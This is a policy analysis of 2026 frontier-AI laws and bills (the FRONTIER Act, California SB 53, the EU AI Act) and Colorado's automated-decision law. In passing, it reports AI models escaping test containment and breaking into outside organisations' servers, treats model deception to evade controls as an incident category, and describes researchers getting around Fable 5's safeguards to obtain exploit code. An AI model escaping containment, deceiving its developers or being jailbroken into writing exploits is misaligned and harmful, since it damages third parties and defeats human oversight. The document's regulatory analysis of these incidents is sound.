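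The most elaborate American trigger for coverage is in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. It has not become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan has since produced a revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined. The details here are from the July text.

That text defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and expressly counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results). Any company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". Two higher tiers depend on the company's revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Representative Trahan's office explains that developers in each tier have all the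 duties of the tiers below it.

The state laws are simpler. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that California, New York and Illinois all use the 10^26 threshold and apply a revenue test only to identify "large" developers. Amendments to California's SB 53 raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to the state's Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

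| Law or bill | Test for the model | Test for the company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 operations, or a decision by the European Commission | None |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Large: revenue above $500 million a year |
| New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26 | Large: a revenue test |
| Illinois SB 315 | Above 10^26 | Large: a revenue test |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 bill) | Above 10^26 | Large: over three years, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion. Very large: revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion |

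Under the EU's law, unlike the others, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is only presumed to have the "high impact capabilities" that put it in the systemic-risk class. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as belonging to the class after considering seven criteria, including its size, training data, benchmark results and number of users.

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer a sample trigger that sets no threshold for the model itself. It would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research aimed at broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They present the figure as an illustration and say that legislators could change it, or count only spending on compute. The FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold is much easier to meet, because a company has three years to reach it.

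### Three firms

The companies below are invented. Their finances have been steady for three years, and all of them sell in California and the EU unless stated otherwise.

Tern Research has wealthy investors. It spends $1.5 billion a year on AI and earns about $2 million. It is training its first model, with 3 × 10^26 operations, and does not intend to release it.

Dunmore Systems is an established software company that has trained one large model for its own products, using 1.2 × 10^26 operations. It has $700 million in annual revenue, mostly from ordinary software, and spends $250 million a year on AI.

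Larch has revenue of $90 million and spends $60 million on AI. It makes small models by training them on the outputs of a much larger one, a technique called distillation. Its best model has 20 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took 1.8 × 10^24 operations. This model writes code nearly as well as the large one.

| | Tern | Dunmore | Larch |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumed to have systemic risk, if Tern ever offers the model in the EU | Presumed to have systemic risk | Only if the Commission designates the model |
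| California SB 53 | Covered, but not as a large developer | Covered as a large developer | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act | Lowest tier | Lowest tier | Not covered |
| $1 billion yearly spending | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Strangely, the FRONTIER Act puts Tern in the same tier as Dunmore. Tern has spent $4.5 billion in three years, but the higher tiers require revenue as well as spending. The main publication duty in its tier is a report when a developer releases a model, and Tern isn't releasing one. It would still have to report serious safety incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that an earlier draft from the same sponsors, the Great American AI Act, counted a company as a frontier developer only if its revenue was above $50 million. That draft would have left Tern out completely.

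The $50 million revenue test has no clear purpose. The large tier also requires $1 billion of spending on AI, so the test excludes only frontier developers that have spent that much but have less than $50 million in revenue. Tern fits that description, but no ordinary startup does. Congress could delete the test without burdening small firms.

California has a similar problem. Dunmore counts as large because of software that may be unrelated to AI, while Tern does not count as large even though it is training a bigger model.

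None of the American laws in the table covers Larch. An earlier version of SB 53 might have, but according to the Assembly committee, legislators excluded models below the compute threshold as one of several changes to meet opponents' concerns. Senator Warner's definition could cover Larch if its model is good enough at something dangerous, such as hacking.

The result could also change if Larch downloaded a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tuned it slightly. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training run together with the fine-tuning, so an afternoon of fine-tuning might make Larch a frontier developer. SB 1047 avoided this by setting a separate threshold for fine-tuning, at 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. The FRONTIER Act should also have a separate threshold for fine-tuning.

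### Objections to compute

In September 2024, the month of the SB 1047 veto, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. It did better on many tasks when given more time to reason, but measures of training compute don't include the compute used for that reasoning. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, sees the same problem in the EU's AI Act, which counts the cumulative compute used for training. Officials would have to interpret that phrase quite broadly to cover reasoning at run time.

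Supporters of a compute threshold can reply that it doesn't have to measure danger precisely to identify the companies whose models need a closer look, and that a developer can know before training whether it will cross the threshold. The FRONTIER Act also counts the compute used for reinforcement learning, which accounts for part of the improvement in reasoning. But Ball and Ramakrishnan expect developers to rely increasingly on reinforcement learning methods that need much less compute than the main training run, so counting them may not help much.

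Small models are a more serious problem. OpenAI also released o1-mini, which was far smaller than o1 but beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. A few months later, o3-mini matched o1 in both. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it unlikely that either small model crossed 10^26.

A compute threshold would cover OpenAI, because it also trains very large models. But the FRONTIER Act requires a large developer's safety framework to cover only its frontier models, so a covered company could leave its small models out. Ball and Ramakrishnan sensibly suggest that a large model could bring a company under the law, and the duties could then extend to all the company's risky activities. That still would not cover Larch, which has never trained a large model.

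In principle, the EU can cover Larch by designation. Caputo expects the 10^25 threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because the AI Office has few staff and needs a cutoff to decide which models to examine. If Caputo is right, the Commission may not examine Larch until something goes wrong.

Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a system of dozens or hundreds of small models is really less dangerous than one large model just because each small model took less compute to train. Warner's definition could cover such a system. But if a firm like Pellworth connects models from three developers and the combination turns out to be good at hacking, a law aimed at developers has no obvious person to regulate, because nobody trained the combined system.

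Finally, people disagree about what to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several disputes:

- If one model writes training data for another, does the compute used to write it count?
- Does compute count if the developer spent it on an experimental technique that failed?
- If a model keeps learning after release, is all its later use also training?
- If a covered model invents a more efficient design, does the law also cover a new model that uses the design but falls below the line?

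States could define "frontier model" differently, so the same model might qualify in New York but not in California. Companies would also have a reason to stay just below the threshold, and regulators would have a reason to audit them.

These problems are real, but they mostly affect models near the threshold. Tern's model, at three times the threshold, is covered whether or not its total includes a failed experiment. AI spending is no easier to define. The FRONTIER Act needs a long definition of it that applies however a company accounts for the expense. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text would require officials to decide whether research has the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing something comparable to human thinking, which seems harder than counting operations.

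### Objections to company size

The case for a spending trigger is partly practical. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the list of leading models, so legislators would have to update the trigger less often. They also argue that generalists can follow changes in spending more easily than changes in training methods. A high spending threshold also exempts startups.

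But the next dangerous model could come from a startup. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger counts planned spending, so it would cover a well-funded lab in its first year. The FRONTIER Act checks revenue and spending every month and applies its lowest tier as soon as a company starts training a large enough model. As long as reaching the frontier costs billions, a newcomer will usually meet one of these criteria before it gets there.

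The assumption about cost may not last. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that automated AI research could find designs that need far less training compute, and they argue against compute thresholds on that basis. The same argument applies equally to their own proposal, since a company that needs less compute also needs less money.

A company might also divide its spending among several subsidiaries. The usual answer is to add affiliates' spending together, as the FRONTIER Act does. But the Act's July text defines affiliates as companies linked by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out subsidiaries that the developer owns directly, which are the most common kind. Adding "directly or" before that phrase would fix the problem.

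Thresholds are harder to apply to foreign developers. The FRONTIER Act applies to companies operating in "interstate or foreign commerce", so it covers, in principle, a developer in Shanghai with American customers. But the developer may not publish accounts that an American official can check, and if it gives its models away, it may have too little revenue to reach the higher tiers. Compute has a small advantage here because, unlike the company's budget, it can be roughly estimated with the help of published model weights. Anyone can count the parameters, and a regulator then needs only the amount of training data to estimate the compute used.

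Neither trigger gives a government power over a company with no staff or assets in its territory. This limit is a reason to supplement frontier laws with other measures, but it hardly favours either trigger.

### Who can change the trigger

A fixed threshold for training compute will cover more and more unremarkable models as computing power gets cheaper. Developers will also be able to build dangerous models below the threshold as training methods improve. Someone therefore needs the power to raise or lower it.

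The European Commission can amend the 10^25 figure and add benchmarks as algorithms and hardware improve. California legislators removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a developer by regulation. SB 53 instead provides for periodic recommendations on its definitions, and the legislature decides whether to act on them. New York's law gives its regulator some power to make rules.

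The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but never lower them. The Under Secretary must review them at least every two years, and a change takes effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. The ban on lowering thresholds protects small developers from an official who wants to expand the law. But it conflicts with the bill's instruction to set each threshold where it will cover the developers that present catastrophic risk, taking better algorithms into account. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability each year, then after two years a developer could match today's 10^26 model with 2.5 × 10^25 operations, and the Under Secretary could not lower the compute threshold to cover it.

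An American official could not easily avoid this by reading the law broadly. The LawAI paper says that a regulation generally cannot override a statutory definition. Courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, and under the "major questions" doctrine they look for clear permission from Congress before an agency makes a decision of great economic or political importance. If Congress wants the threshold to be able to fall, it has to write that into the bill.

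Even then, lowering the threshold would be a poor way to cover Larch, because a threshold below 1.8 × 10^24 would also cover many harmless models, and their developers would have a fair complaint. Congress would do better to copy the Commission's power to designate a single model, and to pay for enough testers to use that power.

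## Choosing the duties and powers that apply to frontier developers

A law that covers Quillon has to set out what Quillon must do and what officials can do if Quillon doesn't comply. Private companies now make most of the decisions that such a law could affect.

| Point of control | Who decides now | What governments can do |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chip makers choose their customers | The US Commerce Department can require export licences |
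| Cloud computing | Cloud companies choose their customers | Little under the state frontier laws, which put duties on developers |
| Training | The developer | Nobody has to approve a training run |
| Internal use | The developer | Lawyers dispute whether the EU's powers apply |
| Model weights | The developer guards or publishes them | California makes large developers describe their security |
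| Release | The developer | The European Commission can restrict a model in the EU, and the Commerce Department has used export controls to similar effect |

Governments have had the most practice regulating chips, but they don't always use their powers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs American export controls. S&P Global (2026) reports that the bureau wants its enforcement budget raised from $122 million to $301 million, although by July it had not added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. Chip controls also do little about a company that already has chips and uses them carelessly. A U.S. Senate bill from the 2023–2024 Congress would have put frontier models, chips and cloud computing under a single AI Safety Review Office, but it did not pass.

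### Limiting danger and choosing a direction

Almost all existing rules limit danger and otherwise leave developers free to choose what they build. Suppose Quillon can spend next year's budget either on a model that designs antibiotics or on one that is unusually good at persuading people to buy things. California's SB 53 treats the two projects alike unless one creates a catastrophic risk.

The FRONTIER Act would go slightly further by having outside verifiers judge whether the largest developers' safety measures are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier would therefore have to consider what the model is for, but would not compare it with a more useful model the company could have built instead.

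The pace of development gets a little more attention. Anthropic thinks AI systems may soon be able to improve themselves, so it has called for the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. At present, only developers can do this, and each only for its own models. Transformer also reports that senior Trump administration officials have discussed taking government stakes in the major AI companies. A large enough stake could let the government influence which capabilities a company pursues, which no frontier law now attempts.

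### Published safety frameworks

The lightest duty is to publish a plan. According to the think tank Brookings, SB 53 requires a large developer to post a company-wide framework describing how it identifies, assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than fifty deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must also cover independent assessments, internal governance, the security of unreleased weights and incident response. New York and Illinois have enacted very similar provisions.

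A safety plan takes little effort to write, and it gives employees, journalists and prosecutors promises to compare with what the company does. But a plan alone doesn't stop a company from doing anything dangerous, and the company can keep it vague. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, gives the example of xAI. Its founder, Elon Musk, often talks about existential risk from superintelligence, but its framework describes its safety practices only briefly and in general terms, and California has no realistic way to demand more.

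Penalties may even make frameworks vaguer. If a law punishes a company for breaking its own promises, the company's lawyers will advise it to promise less. The FRONTIER Act's answer is to have the Under Secretary of Commerce set minimum requirements within 180 days of enactment and review them every year. A large developer that significantly changed its framework would have to publish its reasons within 30 days. It could black out trade secrets and security details, but officials would get the full copy. (These provisions are from the July text, not Trahan's November revision.)

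### Incident reports

An incident report tells officials about an event that a company might otherwise keep to itself. Under the July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, a developer would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", down from 15 days in the June draft. If the incident created an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

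- someone gets unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of the model
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk

Only the second requires any harm. SB 53 is much narrower because it counts a loss of control only if someone dies or is physically injured, so it would not count the break-in at Hugging Face, which injured nobody.

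However, the House bill does not define "loss of control", and the 72 hours begin only when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The alert that OpenAI's staff saw weeks before the Hugging Face break-in might therefore not have required a report. The reports would also be confidential, so a company whose servers a model had entered would not learn of it from them. Officials would publish only anonymous, aggregated information once a year from 2028.

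The EU already requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, but LawAI finds that the duty depends on one unclear definition. LawAI would interpret that definition more broadly, in line with its purpose, and give companies stronger incentives to report voluntarily. But if companies really are investigating tens of thousands of experiments that went wrong, a duty broad enough to cover them all would overwhelm the office that has to read the reports.

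### Audits and who pays for them

An audit checks whether a company does what its framework promises. Illinois has enacted an audit requirement that lets the developer choose and pay the auditor. Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. The Illinois law gives no agency explicit power to write rules that might prevent this. It refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", but the field has hardly any.

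Suppose an auditor expects to earn $15 million from Quillon over the next five years and finds a serious weakness. If it reports the weakness, there is a 50% chance that Quillon will replace the auditor, so its expected loss is $7.5 million. If it keeps quiet, there is a 2% chance of a disaster that investigators trace back to the audit, which would cost the auditor $200 million. The expected loss from silence is only $4 million, so the auditor has a financial incentive to keep quiet.

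Now suppose that government examiners repeat one audit in ten, and that an auditor who missed something this serious loses a licence worth $100 million. This adds $10 million to the expected cost of staying silent, which makes reporting the problem cheaper. The auditor's incentive to report depends on both the size of the penalty and the chance that someone checks before a disaster.

The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to be audited annually. It would forbid the auditor and the developer from holding financial interests in each other, and would ban payments that depend on the audit's result. These are good rules, but the developer could still pick a lenient auditor. The audit would also test only whether the developer had followed its own framework, which might be a bad one.

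Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to judge whether their safety measures are adequate. The verifier would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. It would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. Bullock complained that under the June draft a developer might not have to act on a verifier's recommendations. The July text requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

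Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the government to do most of the examining itself and eventually to assign a verifier for each type of risk (*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, 2026). In a separate paper, the group argues that government must start the work because no independent private market for it exists yet. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) prefers private verifiers because they are more agile than a federal regulator and can use the same kinds of technology as the developers.

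Assigning verifiers is the better answer to the conflict of interest, since Quillon can't replace an auditor it didn't choose. But it doesn't settle what the auditors should measure. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law and found that the blueprint's audits and severe-risk evaluations rely on methods that do not yet exist, so a government examiner would lack them too.

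### A duty of care

A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable precautions, whether or not it has promised to. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators debated giving the commerce secretary power to ask developers for proof that they take such precautions. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported in late September that the talks had stalled, that Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had not agreed on a bill, and that no committee would act before the November election. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

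A duty of care could be considerably stricter than the FRONTIER Act's test for very large developers, which requires only that a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $200 billion and a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, so the model passes. Now suppose a $1 billion safeguard would halve the chance of disaster, preventing $50 billion of expected harm. Any sensible standard of reasonable care would require the safeguard, but the FRONTIER Act's test would not, because the model passes without it.

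A duty of care covers dangers that no legislator thought to list. But it requires "reasonable" care, which usually means something like accepted good practice, and frontier developers have had little time to develop any. A developer might not learn what the law required until an official or a court had judged its conduct. Careful companies would spend a lot on lawyers because of this uncertainty, and careless ones might risk breaking the law.

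### Orders to fix or stop a model

If officials think a model is dangerous now, they need the power to issue orders to its developer. A corrective order requires the developer to fix a particular fault but lets it keep operating. The European Commission has had powers of this kind since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require changes and restrict the model's sale in the EU. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would let the federal Attorney General, and state attorneys general who opted in, ask a court to enforce the Act's duties.

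Corrective orders impose little burden when everyone knows what is wrong and how to fix it. But if a regulator ordered a developer to stop a model from getting around obstacles, present methods might not allow the developer to comply.

Emergency suspension is a stronger power. According to Representative Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could request a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

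These limits are sensible, but the word "imminent" restricts the Secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material *risk* of mass casualties or very large damage. Under a literal reading, the Secretary could act whenever such a risk exists, even if the disaster itself is years away. Congress should specify that the harm itself must be near.

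Suspension also harms people who did nothing wrong. If the Secretary suspended Quillon's model, 2,000 employers could lose their screening products overnight.

The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales, which is $600 million for a company that sells $20 billion a year. Under the FRONTIER Act, a continuing breach of the framework or reporting duties, at $1 million a day, would cost that much after 600 days, and a breach of an emergency order, at $10 million a day, would cost that much after 60.

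### Approval before release

The strictest option is to require permission before anyone releases a frontier model. Neither the EU nor the United States does this. Bullock notes that Trump administration officials had considered mandatory licensing modeled on the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. But President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary scheme instead. Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) says that under this scheme developers give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before release, cut from 90 in earlier drafts. Defense One (2026) reported that the order also forbids federal agencies to impose licensing or preclearance requirements.

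Requiring approval before release can stop a dangerous model before anyone downloads it, which no later order can do once the weights are published. But it would delay every model, including the harmless ones. Approvals would probably get slower over time, because an official who approves a bad model gets the blame, while few people notice the benefits lost when a good model arrives six months late. And until the evaluation methods exist, passing would be little evidence that a model is safe.

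Approval before release also comes too late to prevent accidents during testing. OpenAI would never have sought approval for the unreleased prototype in the Hugging Face case.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer could not develop or operate a frontier model without filing a yearly statement of its identity, addresses and main owners, and paying a fee. This requirement resembles a licence but isn't one, because the registration provision gives no grounds for refusing a company that files and pays.

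| | State laws (California, New York, Illinois) | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act (July 2026 bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety measures | Publish a framework | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Publish a framework that meets federal minimums |
| Incident reports | Yes | Yes, with unclear scope | Within 72 hours |
| Outside checks | Yearly audits in Illinois | The Commission can evaluate models | Yearly audits, plus licensed verifiers for very large developers |
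| Power to stop a model | None specific to frontier models | The Commission can restrict sale in the EU | Emergency orders of 45 or 90 days |
| Approval before release | No | No | No |

### The Fable 5 order

On June 9, 2026, a week after the executive order, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known time the United States had used export controls this way.

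Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), this began when researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested other models and found that many less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

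The government has given much less detail. S&P Global reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order was based on the government's own assessment of the risks of spreading the model. Kessler would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, but said, "It wasn't based on a phone call." Other departments did not review the order, and Kessler said that letters of this type do not require such a review.

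The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic promised the government early access to future models, quick warnings about ways around its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune.

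Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the order was justified. Anthropic had an obvious interest in describing the weakness as minor, and the government published no evidence that it was serious. The order's design is easier to criticise. It restricted access by nationality, so on paper an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a Canadian hospital could not, though in practice it cut off everybody. Several members of the committee objected to policy being made by private letter. Bullock calls the result a de facto licensing regime, which came ten days after an executive order had ruled licensing out.

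The episode did show that the government can get a model switched off within days. The FRONTIER Act would not have prevented that, since the 18 days would have fit within a 45-day provisional order. But the Secretary would have had to state the reasons for the order and the conditions for lifting it, and Anthropic could have demanded a hearing. The Act would also make its emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. An official who gave another national security reason might still be able to send a letter like the one in June, and Congress should close that gap too.

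### The summer break-ins and the EU's inquiries

By late August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models, had all announced serious failures to contain AI agents, according to LawAI. In the Anthropic case that concerns the EU, a model got onto the internet during a test and entered the systems of three outside organisations. No American agency had clear authority over how these tests were run, and the FRONTIER Act was still a bill.

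The EU had a law in force, and its AI Office had gained enforcement powers on August 2. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the office reportedly found them insufficient and then sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the first requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

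Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. The Commission also wants to know whether the break-ins affected any EU-based organisations. Officially, it has only sent requests and is still assessing the replies.

The main legal obstacle is the AI Act's research exemption. Some lawyers argue that it puts pre-release testing outside the Commission's authority, and both incidents happened during tests. But people familiar with the Commission's preparations think the break-ins could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

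The exemption makes sense for a test that stays in the laboratory, because regulators have little reason to supervise every experiment and doing so would slow research, including safety research. The exemption makes much less sense once a test has entered someone else's servers. The Commission's case may also be stronger where a model involved was already on sale in the EU, because the developer's duty to assess and reduce that model's risks already applied. Its case looks weakest for a prototype that the company never meant to sell.

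If the lawyers are right, the EU's frontier rules do not apply where this harm arises. Legislators could fix this by keeping the research exemption but requiring developers to contain their tests and report any escape. The FRONTIER Act avoids the problem by covering companies as soon as they begin training a frontier model. It would also require large developers to send officials a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

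### Voluntary agreement or binding rules

By September 2026, developers had made new voluntary commitments to give outsiders more visibility into frontier development. The best argument for voluntary commitments is that nobody yet knows how to oversee frontier development properly. Companies and government testers can change a voluntary procedure that proves useless in a week, while Congress might take years to amend a statute. Voluntary commitments can also go further than the law. SB 53 does not require developers to give the government early access to a model, but Anthropic has promised to do so. Kessler told the House committee that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security.

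Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and nineteen other organisations replied to this argument in a letter to Senate leaders on September 16. They welcomed the commitments but pointed out that the companies decide how far these extend. They asked for mandatory government standards, independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. Brookings has similarly argued for compulsory audits, with criminal and civil penalties for serious violations.

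The events of 2026 mostly support the letter. The AI Office asked formally because what the companies had offered was not enough. A voluntary agreement does not bind a newcomer like Tern, the invented lab that has signed nothing, and it puts companies that honor it at a disadvantage. If containing tests properly takes Quillon a month and its rivals skip it, Quillon falls a month behind each time. Anthropic wants the rules written into "strong regulation" that applies equally to all frontier developers.

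The American scheme isn't really voluntary. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now know the bureau has tools to limit the spread of their models. Developers therefore face a threat with no published rule on how to avoid it. This is worse for them than a clear statute and no better for the public, because an official can decide not to use the threat and never explain why.

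The immaturity of testing is still a good reason not to require approval before release, but it is a much weaker reason to delay everything else. Officials don't need new science to check whether a company cut off a dangerous test from the internet, or whether it reported an escape within three days. Bullock adds that a government cannot build expertise in a few months once a crisis has started, so it needs to begin with the duties it can already enforce. A law could start with containment, incident reports and emergency orders that expire, then add approval if testers learn what passing a test should mean.

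## Defining which decisions count as consequential

Unlike a frontier law, a law about decisions could make Harrow Freight explain why it rejected Teresa Boyle, but its drafters would first have to define which decisions it covers. American statutes often call these "consequential decisions", meaning those that grant, deny or price something important to a person, such as a job, a home or a loan. A workable definition also has to specify which subjects are included, how much the AI must contribute, and which step of a longer process counts as the decision.

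Legislators can define consequential decisions by listing the subjects covered or by setting a general test, such as a "significant" effect on the person. A list makes it easier for companies to know whether the law applies to them, but it leaves gaps. The EU's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but not private landlords' screening of tenants, although being refused a flat can do more harm than being refused a loan. A general test could cover tenant screening, but its limits would be unclear until courts had decided enough cases.

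It is harder to define how much an AI must contribute to a decision for the law to apply. If a law covers only AI that decides alone, a company can avoid it by having an employee click "approve". If it covers any contribution at all, it applies even when a recruiter glances at a score and ignores it. Most of the legal argument is therefore about words like "substantially" and "materially".

Which step counts as the decision gets less attention, but it matters a great deal to Boyle, whose application never reached the recruiter. If only the final choice among the forty counts, nobody made a decision about Boyle. Counting the choice of whose applications to read as well would mean that the AI made a decision about Boyle almost alone.

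### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado has answered these questions twice. Its 2024 law, SB 24-205, was the country's first comprehensive state AI law, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). It required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to use reasonable care. Governor Jared Polis signed it while complaining of its "complex compliance regime", and later set up a working group to revise it. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump singled out the law as "excessive State regulation", according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The AI company xAI sued in April 2026 to block the law, and the U.S. Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side.

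Sponsors introduced SB 26-189 on May 1, 2026, the Senate gave it final approval on May 12 by 34 votes to 1, and Polis signed it on May 14, according to the official summary, Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). It applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the new law drops the duty of care and the impact assessments, and mainly requires notices, explanations and a chance for human review.

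The new law applies to technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, whereas the 2024 law applied to "high-risk systems". This changes the scope less than the wording suggests, because the 2024 law defined a high-risk system as one that made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in one. But the 2024 law counted a factor as substantial if it could alter the outcome, while the new law requires that the AI's output actually affect it.

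The text of Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines a consequential decision as one about a person's access to, eligibility for, selection for or compensation in any of seven domains:

- education
- employment
- buying or renting a home in Colorado
- financial or lending services
- insurance
- health care
- essential government services and public benefits

The 2024 law also covered legal services, which are no longer on the list, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Employment means work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, so Harrow could use any software to hire freelance dispatchers. The EU's list, by contrast, includes access to self-employment. Differences in price or terms count only if they are likely to seriously limit or delay a person's access, or effectively deny it. A slightly more expensive car loan probably wouldn't count, but a rental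 deposit that the applicant can't pay probably would.

An output materially influences a decision if it meets two conditions. It must be a "non-de minimis factor", meaning more than a trivial one, and it must affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying". The word "constraining" matters for Boyle because cutting 600 applications to 40 limits whom the recruiter can choose. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft rules, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), are consistent with this reading. In one example, an employer uses AI to pick 10 of 87 applicants for interviews, and the other 77 must get notices even though the employer has not hired anyone yet.

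The statute excludes advertising, search, fraud prevention and cybersecurity. It also excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review, as long as they produce no score, ranking or other inference that materially influences the outcome. It excludes general chatbots if nobody markets or intends them for consequential decisions and their usage policy forbids that use.

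Some institutions are also largely exempt. Insurers subject to Colorado's separate law on insurance algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business, and health-care providers and health plans covered by the federal privacy law HIPAA are exempt from most of the duties except when they hire. Two of the seven domains therefore cover much less than they appear to, though there may be good reasons not to regulate an insurer twice.

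### When a score influences a decision

The legislature left the details of "materially influence" to the attorney general. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two readings. Under Standard 1, a company could treat an AI output as immaterial only if its impact was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Standard 2 would also allow this if other, independent factors played a "significantly larger role".

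Suppose Harrow interviews Boyle and one rival, and weights the interview at 75% and Pellworth's score at 25%. Boyle gets 72 for her interview and 58 from Pellworth, while the rival gets 70 and 80. Boyle's total is 0.75 × 72 + 0.25 × 58 = 68.5, and the rival's is 72.5. Boyle loses the job because of Pellworth's score, and Standard 1 would cover it. Under Standard 2, Harrow could argue that the interview played a significantly larger role, so the law does not apply.

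Standard 1 is closer to the statute, because "de minimis" normally means trivial and a quarter of the total isn't trivial. But the October draft adopted Standard 2. Crenshaw (2026) welcomed the choice on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, while consumer groups including EPIC asked for stronger rules.

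Crenshaw also objected to the draft's presumption that an output had materially influenced a decision if it was about the person, had been reviewed by the decision-maker, and was consistent with the outcome. Crenshaw argues that this confuses correlation with causation, since a careful reviewer will often reach the same conclusion as an accurate tool.

The arithmetic supports this objection. Suppose Harrow's recruiter sees all the scores but picks forty of the 600 applicants for unrelated reasons. On average, about 523 of the 560 rejected applicants would have scores outside the top forty (560 × 560/600). When an employer rejects nearly everyone, agreement between the software and the recruiter is very weak evidence that the software influenced the decisions.

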